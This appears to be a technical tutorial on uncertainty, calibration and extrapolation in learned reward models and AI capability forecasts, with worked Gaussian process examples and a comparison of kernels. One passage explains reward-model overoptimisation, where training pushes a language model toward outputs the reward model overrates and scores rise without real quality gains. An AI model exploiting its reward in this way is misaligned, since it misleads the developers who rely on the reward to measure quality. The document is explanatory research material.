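# Calibrated uncertainty and extrapolation in learned reward and capability models

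## What reward and capability models predict, and what honest error bars would mean

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output by how much people would prefer it or how well it meets some other standard. A capability model is a learned function that predicts an AI system's score or success rate from features of the task, the system or its training. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and to choose among several answers to the same question. Evaluators and forecasters use capability models to estimate how well a system will do before anyone has run the task or built the system.

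Reward and capability models learn from a limited set of human judgements or test results, and people then apply them to cases that differ from that set, sometimes a great deal. A single predicted number is a poor guide in those cases, so users also need an error bar, which is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Working out a decent error bar is fairly routine where data are plentiful but much harder where there are none.

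### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt (a user's request) and two responses to it, and picks the better one. To turn such picks into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every response has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of beating a rival is its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^r$, call $r$ the reward, and the formula becomes

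$$p(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted probability of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is two points higher has 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is two points higher and 2.13 if it is two points lower.

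The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2, or an error bar around it, means nothing until a zero point is fixed. Researchers often train several reward models on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but two models that make identical predictions for every comparison can still give the same response rewards that differ by five points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, adds a training penalty that pulls rewards towards zero for this reason. An error bar on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt avoids the problem, because any constant added to both rewards cancels.

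### Two capability models

The first example predicts success from the length of a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, working mostly at the AI evaluation organisation METR, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and ran AI systems on the same set. For each system they fitted the curve

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

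Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person, $h$ is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time (its time horizon), and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, comparing a system with a task, except that measured task time now fixes the zero of the scale. For OpenAI's o3, $h$ came out at about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than $h$. If that ratio is five, $\beta$ is about 0.86, and the curve implies a success rate of roughly 12% on tasks ten times as long as $h$.

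The other example predicts benchmark scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models stay at or below. The estimate follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute that never falls as compute grows and levels off at or below a perfect score. At $10^{24}$ operations, the estimated score is 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems and 0.83 on a test of following instructions.

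### Noise in the answer and gaps in the data

Suppose two annotators read the same pair of responses and prefer different ones. If we asked a few hundred more people, the split might settle at 60 to 40. The extra labels would give us a better estimate of the split, but however many we collected, we still couldn't know which response the next annotator would pick. This remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A reward model would face it when scoring a poem in Welsh if every labelled response were in English prose, even if readers of Welsh all agreed about the poem.

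A predicted preference of 50% can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition for a label that is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The label's total variance is the variance of the predicted probability $p$ across all the models that remain plausible (the epistemic part), plus the average of $p(1-p)$ over those models (the aleatoric part). If annotators have labelled a pair so many times that $p$ is known to be 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For an unfamiliar pair where $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the parts are 0.16 and 0.09. The prediction and total variance are the same in both cases, but suitable labels could remove nearly two thirds of the variance in the second case and none in the first. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty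 in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model, which outputs one score per response, gives no measure of its own uncertainty.

How much uncertainty counts as chance and how much as ignorance depends on what the model knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss with better than even odds, so part of the apparent chance was ignorance. The same is true of capability models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means a model that knows only a task's length would give the agent even odds on a task that long. But on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and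 varies only on the rest. A model with better information about each task could therefore predict much of what seems to be chance when only the length is known.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning and that researchers use it inconsistently. That seems right as a criticism of the theory. In practice, the split still helps in deciding whether to pay for more labels, provided someone has stated which model it refers to.

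### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reward model gives its favoured response a 70% chance of winning in each of a thousand comparisons, that response should win about 700 of them. Coverage is the equivalent measure for ranges. It is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, so 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Both are properties of a set of predictions, so a single loss by the favoured response does not prove a 70% forecast wrong.

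Zhang and colleagues checked the coverage of their curve by fitting it to models from one period and testing it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve came within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is looser than it sounds, because it allows anywhere from none to 4% of new models to score above the curve, and 4% is double the intended share.

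A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose an AI system will complete 90 of 100 short tasks and 10 of 100 long ones. A forecaster who gives all 200 tasks a 50% chance is calibrated, since half of them succeed, but nobody could use those forecasts to decide which tasks to give the system. Giving the short tasks 90% and the long ones 10% is equally calibrated and far more informative. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the weather version, a "climatological" forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution regardless of current conditions. That forecaster's predictions lack sharpness, which measures how concentrated they are and depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. The paper's rule is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration is required because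 a forecaster can always narrow the intervals, even when the outcomes then fall outside them.

Calibration on average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a reward model gives the response it prefers a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 comparisons about programming and 100 about medicine. That response wins 90 of the programming comparisons and 50 of the medical ones, which makes 140 of 200, or 70%. The 70% forecast is too low for programming, and the model's picks on medicine are no better than chance. Gneiting and colleagues analyse a subtler case, due to the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always aims too high, another aims too low by the same amount, and the third aims correctly but states too wide a spread. Every forecast is wrong, yet the frequencies in the pooled record differ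 from the stated probabilities by at most about a third of a percentage point.

### Why the predictions leave the data behind

Those errors cancel only for one mix of cases. If the next 100 comparisons include 10 about programming and 90 about medicine, the favourite will win about 54 of them on average, although the model's stated probability is 70%. Only the mix has changed, not the reward model or people's preferences within each subject. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the process that generated the training data and the process that generates the new cases.

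The relation between input and outcome can also change. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. Even so, later models exceeded the old curve on the mathematics benchmark more often than intended, most clearly in the earliest comparison. Training methods had improved, so the same compute could produce a higher score.

Interpolation is prediction among the training inputs, and extrapolation is prediction outside their range or distribution. If the only input is task length, estimating success on a 20-minute task from results at 10 and 30 minutes is interpolation, and estimating success on a month-long task from results that stop at 30 hours is extrapolation. With many inputs, checking the range of each one is not enough to distinguish the two, because a response can have an ordinary length and vocabulary but combine them in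 a way that no labelled response did. An input that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce is usually called out-of-distribution.

A wrong assumption tends to get caught where there is data to test it. Kwa and colleagues assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption in a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. This flat stretch was found because the data included tasks of those lengths. Beyond the range of the tasks, the straight line can be just as wrong and nobody will notice. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are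 unreliable with its current tasks.

People still extrapolate because their uses for these models require it. Developers train a language model against a reward model in order to change what the language model writes. The standard method rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model, with some weight $w$ on the penalty. As Hahami and colleagues recall, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/w}$, where $r$ is its reward, up to a common factor. If $w$ is 0.5, a response whose reward is two points too high has its probability multiplied by about 55 relative to an equally good response with a correct reward. Training therefore favours responses that the reward model overrates. It also moves the outputs away from the responses that annotators labelled, towards ones where scores can rise without any improvement in quality (overoptimisation).

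Forecasters have to extrapolate, because they make predictions about systems that nobody has built. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs in their own results. This shows how much the slope depends on which tasks were in the set, but it can't account for a change in the trend after the last measurement, a risk they mention separately. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the forecast already felt much too conservative, because a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours. The 95% interval on that measurement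 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours.

More data would help in all these cases, but only if it is the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example that has two regions of inputs. All the training labels come from the first region, where they are fair coin flips. In the second region, the label is determined by a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One label from the second region would reveal the bit, but even a million from the first leave it exactly as uncertain as before. In a noisy version of the example where one training case in 10,000 comes from the second region, at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty still remains after 5,000 cases.

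Young's regions are constructed to have nothing in common, but real regions usually share something. Labelled English prose presumably carries some information about a Welsh poem, and an AI system's record on eight-hour tasks some information about its chances on a month-long one. How much has to be assumed, because labels from one region can't measure its link to the other. A narrow error bar in the unlabelled region reflects an assumption that the link is strong, and a wide one reflects an assumption that it is weak. Models that fit the existing data equally well can produce either, so choosing between them requires some justification besides the data.

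## Fitting a Gaussian process and reading its uncertainty

A Gaussian process (GP) makes that justification explicit. Before seeing any data, the user states how strongly the results at different inputs should resemble each other. Every prediction and error bar then follows from that assumption and the data by a short calculation. With two data points, we can do the calculation by hand and still see most of what can go wrong.

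### From assumption to prediction

We could describe a guess about one unknown score with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which needs only a mean and a variance. A GP does the same for a whole function. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. As Rasmussen and Williams explain in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), the standard textbook, two ingredients specify a GP completely. The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data arrive, and users often set it to zero. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

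$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance $s^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from its mean. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be while their function values remain noticeably correlated. This correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three.

Now suppose we have $n$ measurements, listed in $y$, each equal to the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. At a new input $x_*$, the function's value still has a Gaussian distribution. If the mean function is zero, its mean and variance are

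$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

$K$ is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, and $\sigma_n^2 I$ adds the noise variance along its diagonal. $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new input and each measured one. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The kernel values in $k_*$ give more weight to measurements close to the new input, and the inverse of $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ reduces the weight of measurements that largely repeat one another. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by an amount that depends on how informative the measurements are about the new input. This variance covers only epistemic uncertainty, so an interval for a new noisy measurement must use the variance plus $\sigma_n^2$.

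### Two scores and three predictions

Let $x$ count tenfold increases in training compute above some baseline. Suppose two AI systems, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, score 1.0 and 1.5 on a benchmark in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Those scores correspond to success rates of 73% and 82%. Take a zero mean, a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Then

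$$K + 0.1I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.10 & 0.61 \\ 0.61 & 1.10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K + 0.1I)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.31 & -0.72 \\ -0.72 & 1.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

Halfway between the two systems, at $x = 1.5$, both entries of $k_*$ are 0.88 and each score gets a weight of 0.517. The prediction is 0.517 × (1.0 + 1.5) = 1.29. The variance is 1 − 0.913 = 0.087, so the standard deviation is 0.30.

At $x = 3$, one step beyond the data, the weights are −0.26 and 0.69 and the prediction is 0.78 ± 0.78. The negative weight means a lower first score would have raised the prediction, so the slope between the two scores has some influence. At $x = 5$, both weights are below 0.02 in size, and the prediction is 0.01 ± 1.00.

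The GP predicts that a system with a thousand times the compute of the better one will succeed about 50% of the time, less often than either system so far. A straight line through the two scores would reach 3.0 at $x = 5$, a success rate of 95%. A score of 3.0 is three standard deviations above the GP's prediction, and the GP assigns a probability of about 1 in 700 to a score that high or higher.

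The ±1.00 is the prior standard deviation. Rasmussen and Williams explain in *Regression*, the second chapter of their book, that the error bars of such a process return to the prior standard deviation far enough from the data. With a prior variance of 4, the error bar at $x = 5$ would have been ±2.00. A wide error bar out there means that the model is as uncertain as it was under the prior, and a zero mean amounts to a prediction that the upward trend will not last. Some other kernels do continue a trend beyond the data.

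### What the variance leaves out

If the two scores were 4.0 and −4.0 instead, the prediction at $x = 1.5$ would be 0, but its error bar would still be 0.30, because the variance formula doesn't contain $y$. With the kernel settings and noise variance fixed, the error bars depend only on where the measurements are.

This is useful for planning. Before running a benchmark at $x = 4$, we can calculate that it would cut the standard deviation at $x = 5$ from 1.00 to 0.81, whatever the score. But surprising scores don't widen the error bars. A swing of eight points within one length scale is strong evidence that the settings are wrong, but the error bars will only reflect it if someone refits the settings.

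### Fitting the settings to the data

The usual method is to choose the settings that make the observed data most probable, averaged over all the functions the GP allows. That probability is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) interprets the log marginal likelihood as a trade-off between a term that rewards fitting the data and a term that penalises complexity. Flexible hyperparameter settings spread their probability over many possible data sets, so they give less to the one that occurred.

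Rasmussen and Williams show the trade-off on data generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 0.3 and refitted the other settings, the estimated noise dropped to 0.00005, because a function that varies so quickly can pass through almost every point. When they fixed it at 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89. The length scale affects how much of the scatter a GP treats as real variation and how much as noise, so its split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the fit. In their example, the marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for the other two.

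Two scores can't do that. The table below varies the length scale in the compute example and leaves the other settings alone.

| Length scale | Likelihood of the two scores (best = 1) | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.56 ± 0.94 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.29 ± 0.30 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.20 ± 0.22 | 1.17 ± 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.19 ± 0.22 | 1.19 ± 0.22 |

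Length scales of 5 and 100 fit the data almost equally well, but their error bars at $x = 5$ differ by a factor of almost three. A length scale of 100 makes the function practically constant, so the GP gives 1.19 ± 0.22 at any plausible amount of compute. The GP does not continue the trend at any of the four length scales.

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) warn that the true length scale may be much shorter than the best-fitting one when the likelihood falls slowly on either side of its peak. The error bars are then too narrow away from the data. They first find a range of length scales that contains the true one with high probability. Then they compute the error bar for the shortest length scale in the range and multiply it by a factor that grows with the width of the range. This is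 deliberately cautious, but the guarantee still assumes that the function came from a GP with the chosen type of kernel.

One could also average the predictions over many settings, weighting each by its probability. If the four length scales in the table have equal prior probability, averaging gives 0.77 ± 0.89 at $x = 5$, which seems a fairer summary than any single row. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) argues that averaging can help even with large data sets, because long ridges of settings can have nearly equal likelihood, and more observations do not always remove them.

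An easier remedy is to put a prior distribution on the length scale. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fitted GPs to functions whose true length scale was 1. With few observations, the maximum-likelihood estimates varied widely. A prior made them steadier but biased them wherever it was inaccurate. *GPRidge* (2026), which uses GPs to search for the paths of chemical reactions, centres its prior on the standard deviation of the training inputs. This guards against a length scale so short that even a near-duplicate of a known molecule looks informative, and against one so long that the search moves toward a wrong answer with high confidence. *GPRidge* also describes an extreme case in which the data are noiseless and every observation differs from the prior mean by the same amount, which makes the best-fitting length scale infinite. Three benchmark scores of exactly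 1.2 would then produce an error bar of zero at every level of compute.

More data from the same range of inputs improves some of the estimates only slowly. *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (Qaqish, Banerjee and Li, 2026) derives how fast the estimates improve as measurements fill a fixed range increasingly densely, assuming that the squared-exponential kernel is correct. Error in the noise variance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a function of one input, error in the length scale shrinks like $(\log n/\log\log n)^{-3/2}$ and error in the prior variance like $(\log n/\log\log n)^{-1/2}$. No other estimator can achieve faster rates. If those rates held exactly, going from a thousand measurements to a million would divide the three errors by about 32, 1.8 and 1.2. The prior variance, which sets the error bar far from the data, improves most slowly.

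A real benchmark curve may not behave like a typical draw from the assumed GP. Hadji and Szábo (2019) proved in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* that, in a simplified model of noisy data, a squared-exponential GP fitted by marginal likelihood gives overconfident intervals for a large class of functions. Widening the intervals by a logarithmic factor corrects this under some extra conditions.

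### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far each data point has been a number. Annotators usually supply choices between two responses instead, and Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to fit a GP to those. They gave the hidden reward function $f$ a GP prior and linked it to choices by

$$p(u \text{ preferred to } w) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(u)-f(w)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

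Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Its graph has nearly the same S shape as the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula describes someone who adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each reward and picks the option with the larger total.

The formulas for the posterior mean and variance no longer apply. A measured score multiplies one bell curve by another, and the product is again a bell curve. A comparison multiplies the bell curve by an S-shaped curve, and the product is lopsided. Chu and Ghahramani replaced it with a Gaussian by Laplace's method, which finds the most probable reward values and matches the curvature of the log-probability there. The search has only one optimum, so it cannot get stuck at a wrong one. For two new items $a$ and $b$, with posterior means $\mu$, variances $v$ and covariance $c_{ab}$,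 the predicted preference is then

$$p(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v_a+v_b-2c_{ab}}}\right)$$

Uncertainty about the difference in reward pulls the prediction towards 50%. Suppose two unrelated items each have a prior variance of 1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, and the first item has won their only comparison. The exact probability that it wins again is 73%. Laplace's method gives 70%, and using the most probable rewards while ignoring their uncertainty gives 78%.

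Comparisons reveal only the difference between the two rewards, so the individual rewards remain poorly known. In this example, each reward's standard deviation starts at 1 and never falls below 0.71, however often the two items are compared. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that uncertainty stays high even at items people have already compared, so rules for choosing what to test next need changing if they were designed for direct measurements.

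Chu and Ghahramani compared their GP method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on five data sets. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000, repeating each test 20 times. The GP made significantly fewer errors on three of the data sets. On one of these, about computer hardware, its error rate was 12.1%, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine. These error rates measure how often the GP picked the right item, but not how accurate its predicted probabilities were.

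The method also assumes that a single hidden reward function ranks every item. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops that assumption, so its model can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With a single reward function, such a cycle can only count as noise, even if the person makes the same choices every time.

### Choosing which comparison to ask for

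Each answer supplies at most one bit of information, so it matters which pairs people see. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, choose the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the reward function. They measure this by subtracting the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about the answer from the total. A pair of identical options scores zero because the answer would be a coin toss whatever the reward function was.

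One test of the rule used a robot arm that learned a version of mini-golf. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which were hidden from the robot. Each person then compared 15 pairs of shots for each of three methods, plus 5 random pairs for testing. A GP with chosen questions predicted 74% of the test answers, while a GP with random questions and a linear reward model with chosen questions each predicted 62%. The robot then played the shot with the highest predicted reward under each method. People gave these shots average marks out of 9 of 6.9 for the GP with chosen questions, 5.1 for the GP with random questions, and 3.4 for the linear model.

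Both of the first method's leads were statistically significant, but the accuracies come from 50 test answers in total, with standard errors of 4 to 7 percentage points. The task also suited the GP, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the area the robot can reach, so the linear model could not represent a preference for a target in the middle. In simulations with a truly linear reward, the linear model learned faster, and the GP eventually matched it.

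The measured benefit of choosing questions carefully depends on the test set. For their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues selected varied test cases because most randomly generated behaviour was dull, such as a car edging back and forth. They warn that on a test set full of such cases, random questions would look as good as chosen ones or better. The method also needs a short list of numerical features. Speed and angle are enough to describe a golf shot, but a chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent.

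Often the aim is only to find the best option, so learning the whole reward function would waste questions. The knowledge gradient, a well-known rule for this purpose, picks the question whose answer should most raise the highest predicted reward. Earlier researchers had only approximated it for comparisons. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula. They noticed that "the first option won" is the same event as "the difference in reward plus Gaussian noise is positive", and the average of a Gaussian variable under such a condition has a known formula. However, the GP they apply it to is still an approximation.

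They compared the knowledge gradient with three other rules on six test functions with two to seven inputs, using simulated answers and 20 random starts. In the low-noise setting, where 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of options came out wrong, the knowledge gradient outperformed the other three on all but one function. It also did well with 30% wrong. The main alternative was an older rule, the expected utility of the best option, which *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes as widely used. That rule picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected reward, which amounts to assuming that people never answer wrongly. In one case study with error-free answers, the older rule did slightly better, ending 0.0182 below the true maximum, compared with 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient, whose formula allowed for wrong answers.

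In that study, the older rule's questions clustered around the estimated best option, while the knowledge gradient's questions were spread out on either side of it. A reward model trained on either rule's questions will have few labels for mediocre and bad options. That does no harm if the only goal is to find a good golf shot, but it could matter a great deal if someone later uses the model to score another system's outputs.

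### Cost

The exact calculation requires factorising the $n \times n$ matrix, which takes about $n^3/6$ operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. With a million measurements, the matrix alone would take up about 8 terabytes in double precision. When the data are comparisons, $n$ is the number of distinct items, so extra comparisons among the same items add little computation.

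Most large applications therefore use an approximation. A common method summarises the data by the function's values at a small set of inputs, called inducing points. Wu and Gardner used at most 200. Fitting remains difficult with this method because, according to *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, the quantity users maximise in place of the exact likelihood has similar or worse ridges.

Another method bases each prediction on only the nearest measurements. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which this method's average error becomes insensitive to the length scale, and the squared-exponential kernel meets them. This is reassuring for predictions with many close neighbours. But for a system with a thousand times more compute than any tested so far, the nearest measurements are all at the edge of the data, and the length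 scale still determines how much weight they get.

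## Choosing the kernel, which decides how the model extrapolates

The length scale is only one setting inside a kernel, and replacing the kernel itself can change a distant forecast far more. Take the same two benchmark scores, 1.0 at $x = 1$ and 1.5 at $x = 2$, and keep the noise variance of 0.1. Now swap the squared-exponential kernel for the linear kernel $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. This kernel assumes a straight line $a + bx$, where the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. To predict the score at $x = 5$ we need

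$$K + 0.1I = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 3.0 \\ 3.0 & 5.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k(5,5) = 26$$

With the linear kernel, the two scores get weights of −1.40 and 2.98, which gives a prediction of 3.07 ± 1.27. The squared-exponential kernel gave 0.01 ± 1.00. Converted to success rates, the one-standard-deviation ranges are 86% to 99% for the linear kernel and 27% to 73% for the squared-exponential. These ranges don't overlap, even though each error bar is correct given its kernel. Between the two systems, at $x = 1.5$, the kernels nearly agree, with 1.23 ± 0.22 for the linear and 1.29 ± 0.30 for the squared-exponential.

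### What each kernel assumes

The table lists six common kernels. It leaves out the overall scale factor and writes τ for the distance between two inputs.

| Kernel | Formula | Functions it favours | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | $e^{-\tau^2/2\ell^2}$ | Very smooth curves | Returns to the prior mean and prior standard deviation |
| Matérn-3/2 | $(1+\sqrt{3}\,\tau/\ell)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,\tau/\ell}$ | Rougher curves | Same as squared-exponential |
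| Linear | $1 + xx'$ | Straight lines | Continues the line, with a steadily growing error bar |
| Periodic | $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi\tau/p)/\ell^2}$ | Patterns that repeat every $p$ | Repeats the pattern forever, with the same error bar each time |
| Changepoint | $s(x)s(x')\,k_1 + (1-s(x))(1-s(x'))\,k_2$ | One kind of behaviour, then another | Follows $k_2$ alone |
| Spectral mixture | $\sum_q w_q\, e^{-2\pi^2 v_q \tau^2}\cos(2\pi\mu_q\tau)$ | Overlapping cycles and trends | Continues each pattern until it fades, then returns to the prior |

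A Matérn-3/2 curve has a slope everywhere, but the slope can change abruptly. In the changepoint kernel, $s(x)$ is a smooth step that falls from 1 to 0, so $k_1$ applies to inputs before the step and $k_2$ to inputs after it. Results from before the step carry no information about the function after it.

*Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (Wilson and Adams, 2013) introduced the spectral mixture kernel. It builds on Bochner's theorem, which implies that any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs is a mixture of cosine waves. Each component of the spectral mixture kernel is a cosine wave of period $1/\mu_q$ whose amplitude decays with distance, and decays faster when $v_q$ is larger. With enough components, it can approximate any kernel of this type.

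They fitted five kernels to the first 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and forecast the next 301 months. The five fits were practically identical over the training months. Over the forecast, the mean squared error was 9.5 for the spectral mixture kernel and between 980 and 1,200 for the other four, and the spectral mixture's 95% band contained the true readings throughout. The comparison somewhat favoured the spectral mixture, because each of the other four was a single simple kernel. It left out the sum of kernels that Rasmussen and Williams had already built by hand for this series.

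The same split between interpolation and extrapolation appears with only two benchmark scores. In the next table, every length scale is 1 and the periodic kernel has a period of 4.

| Kernel | Likelihood of the two scores (linear = 1) | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.64 | 1.29 ± 0.30 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0.57 | 1.24 ± 0.47 | 0.04 ± 1.00 |
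| Periodic | 0.51 | 1.27 ± 0.49 | 0.95 ± 0.30 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.23 ± 0.22 | 3.07 ± 1.27 |
| Linear + squared-exponential | 0.57 | 1.26 ± 0.30 | 2.65 ± 2.62 |

The periodic kernel is the least plausible one for this problem, yet it has the narrowest error bar at $x = 5$. Its period is 4, so it treats a system at $x = 5$ as a repeat of the one at $x = 1$. Nobody expects benchmark scores to repeat with every 10,000-fold increase in compute, but the two scores are still half as probable under that assumption as under a straight line.

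The linear kernel's forecast depends on where we place $x = 0$. Suppose we count tenfold increases in compute from a baseline ten steps lower, so that the same systems sit at $x = 11$ and $x = 12$ and the target at $x = 15$. The forecast drops from 3.07 ± 1.27 to 1.69 ± 0.41, because the prior on the intercept now keeps the line near zero at $x = 0$, eleven steps below the first system. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) uses a version of the kernel with an extra parameter for the centre point, which avoids this problem if we fit it or choose it sensibly.

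None of the six kernels makes scores keep rising with compute or stop at a perfect score. That takes explicit constraints.

### Sums, products and mean functions

A function is a valid kernel only if it never implies a negative variance for any combination of the modelled function's values. Sums and products of kernels are also valid kernels, so we can build complicated kernels from simple ones. Adding two kernels describes a function that is the sum of two independent functions, one from each kernel. Duvenaud and colleagues compare adding kernels to OR, because two inputs count as similar if either kernel makes them similar, and multiplying kernels to AND, because both kernels must make them similar.

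Multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one gives a cycle whose shape drifts over time. Multiplying any kernel by the linear kernel $xx'$ makes the function's swings grow in proportion to $x$. In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) ran an automatic kernel search on monthly airline passenger numbers. The search split the data into a straight line, a drifting yearly cycle with growing swings, a smooth curve and growing noise. The line and the cycle accounted for 98.5% of the variation.

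The other way to continue a trend is to replace the zero mean with a mean function $m(x)$. The prediction then becomes

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\big(y - m(X)\big)$$

where $m(X)$ lists the mean function's values at the measured inputs. The GP now learns departures from $m$, and a squared-exponential GP returns to $m$ far from the data instead of to zero. The variance formula stays the same. Suppose we take the line through our two scores, $m(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x$, as the mean function. There are no departures left to learn, so the prediction at $x = 5$ is 3.00 ± 1.00.

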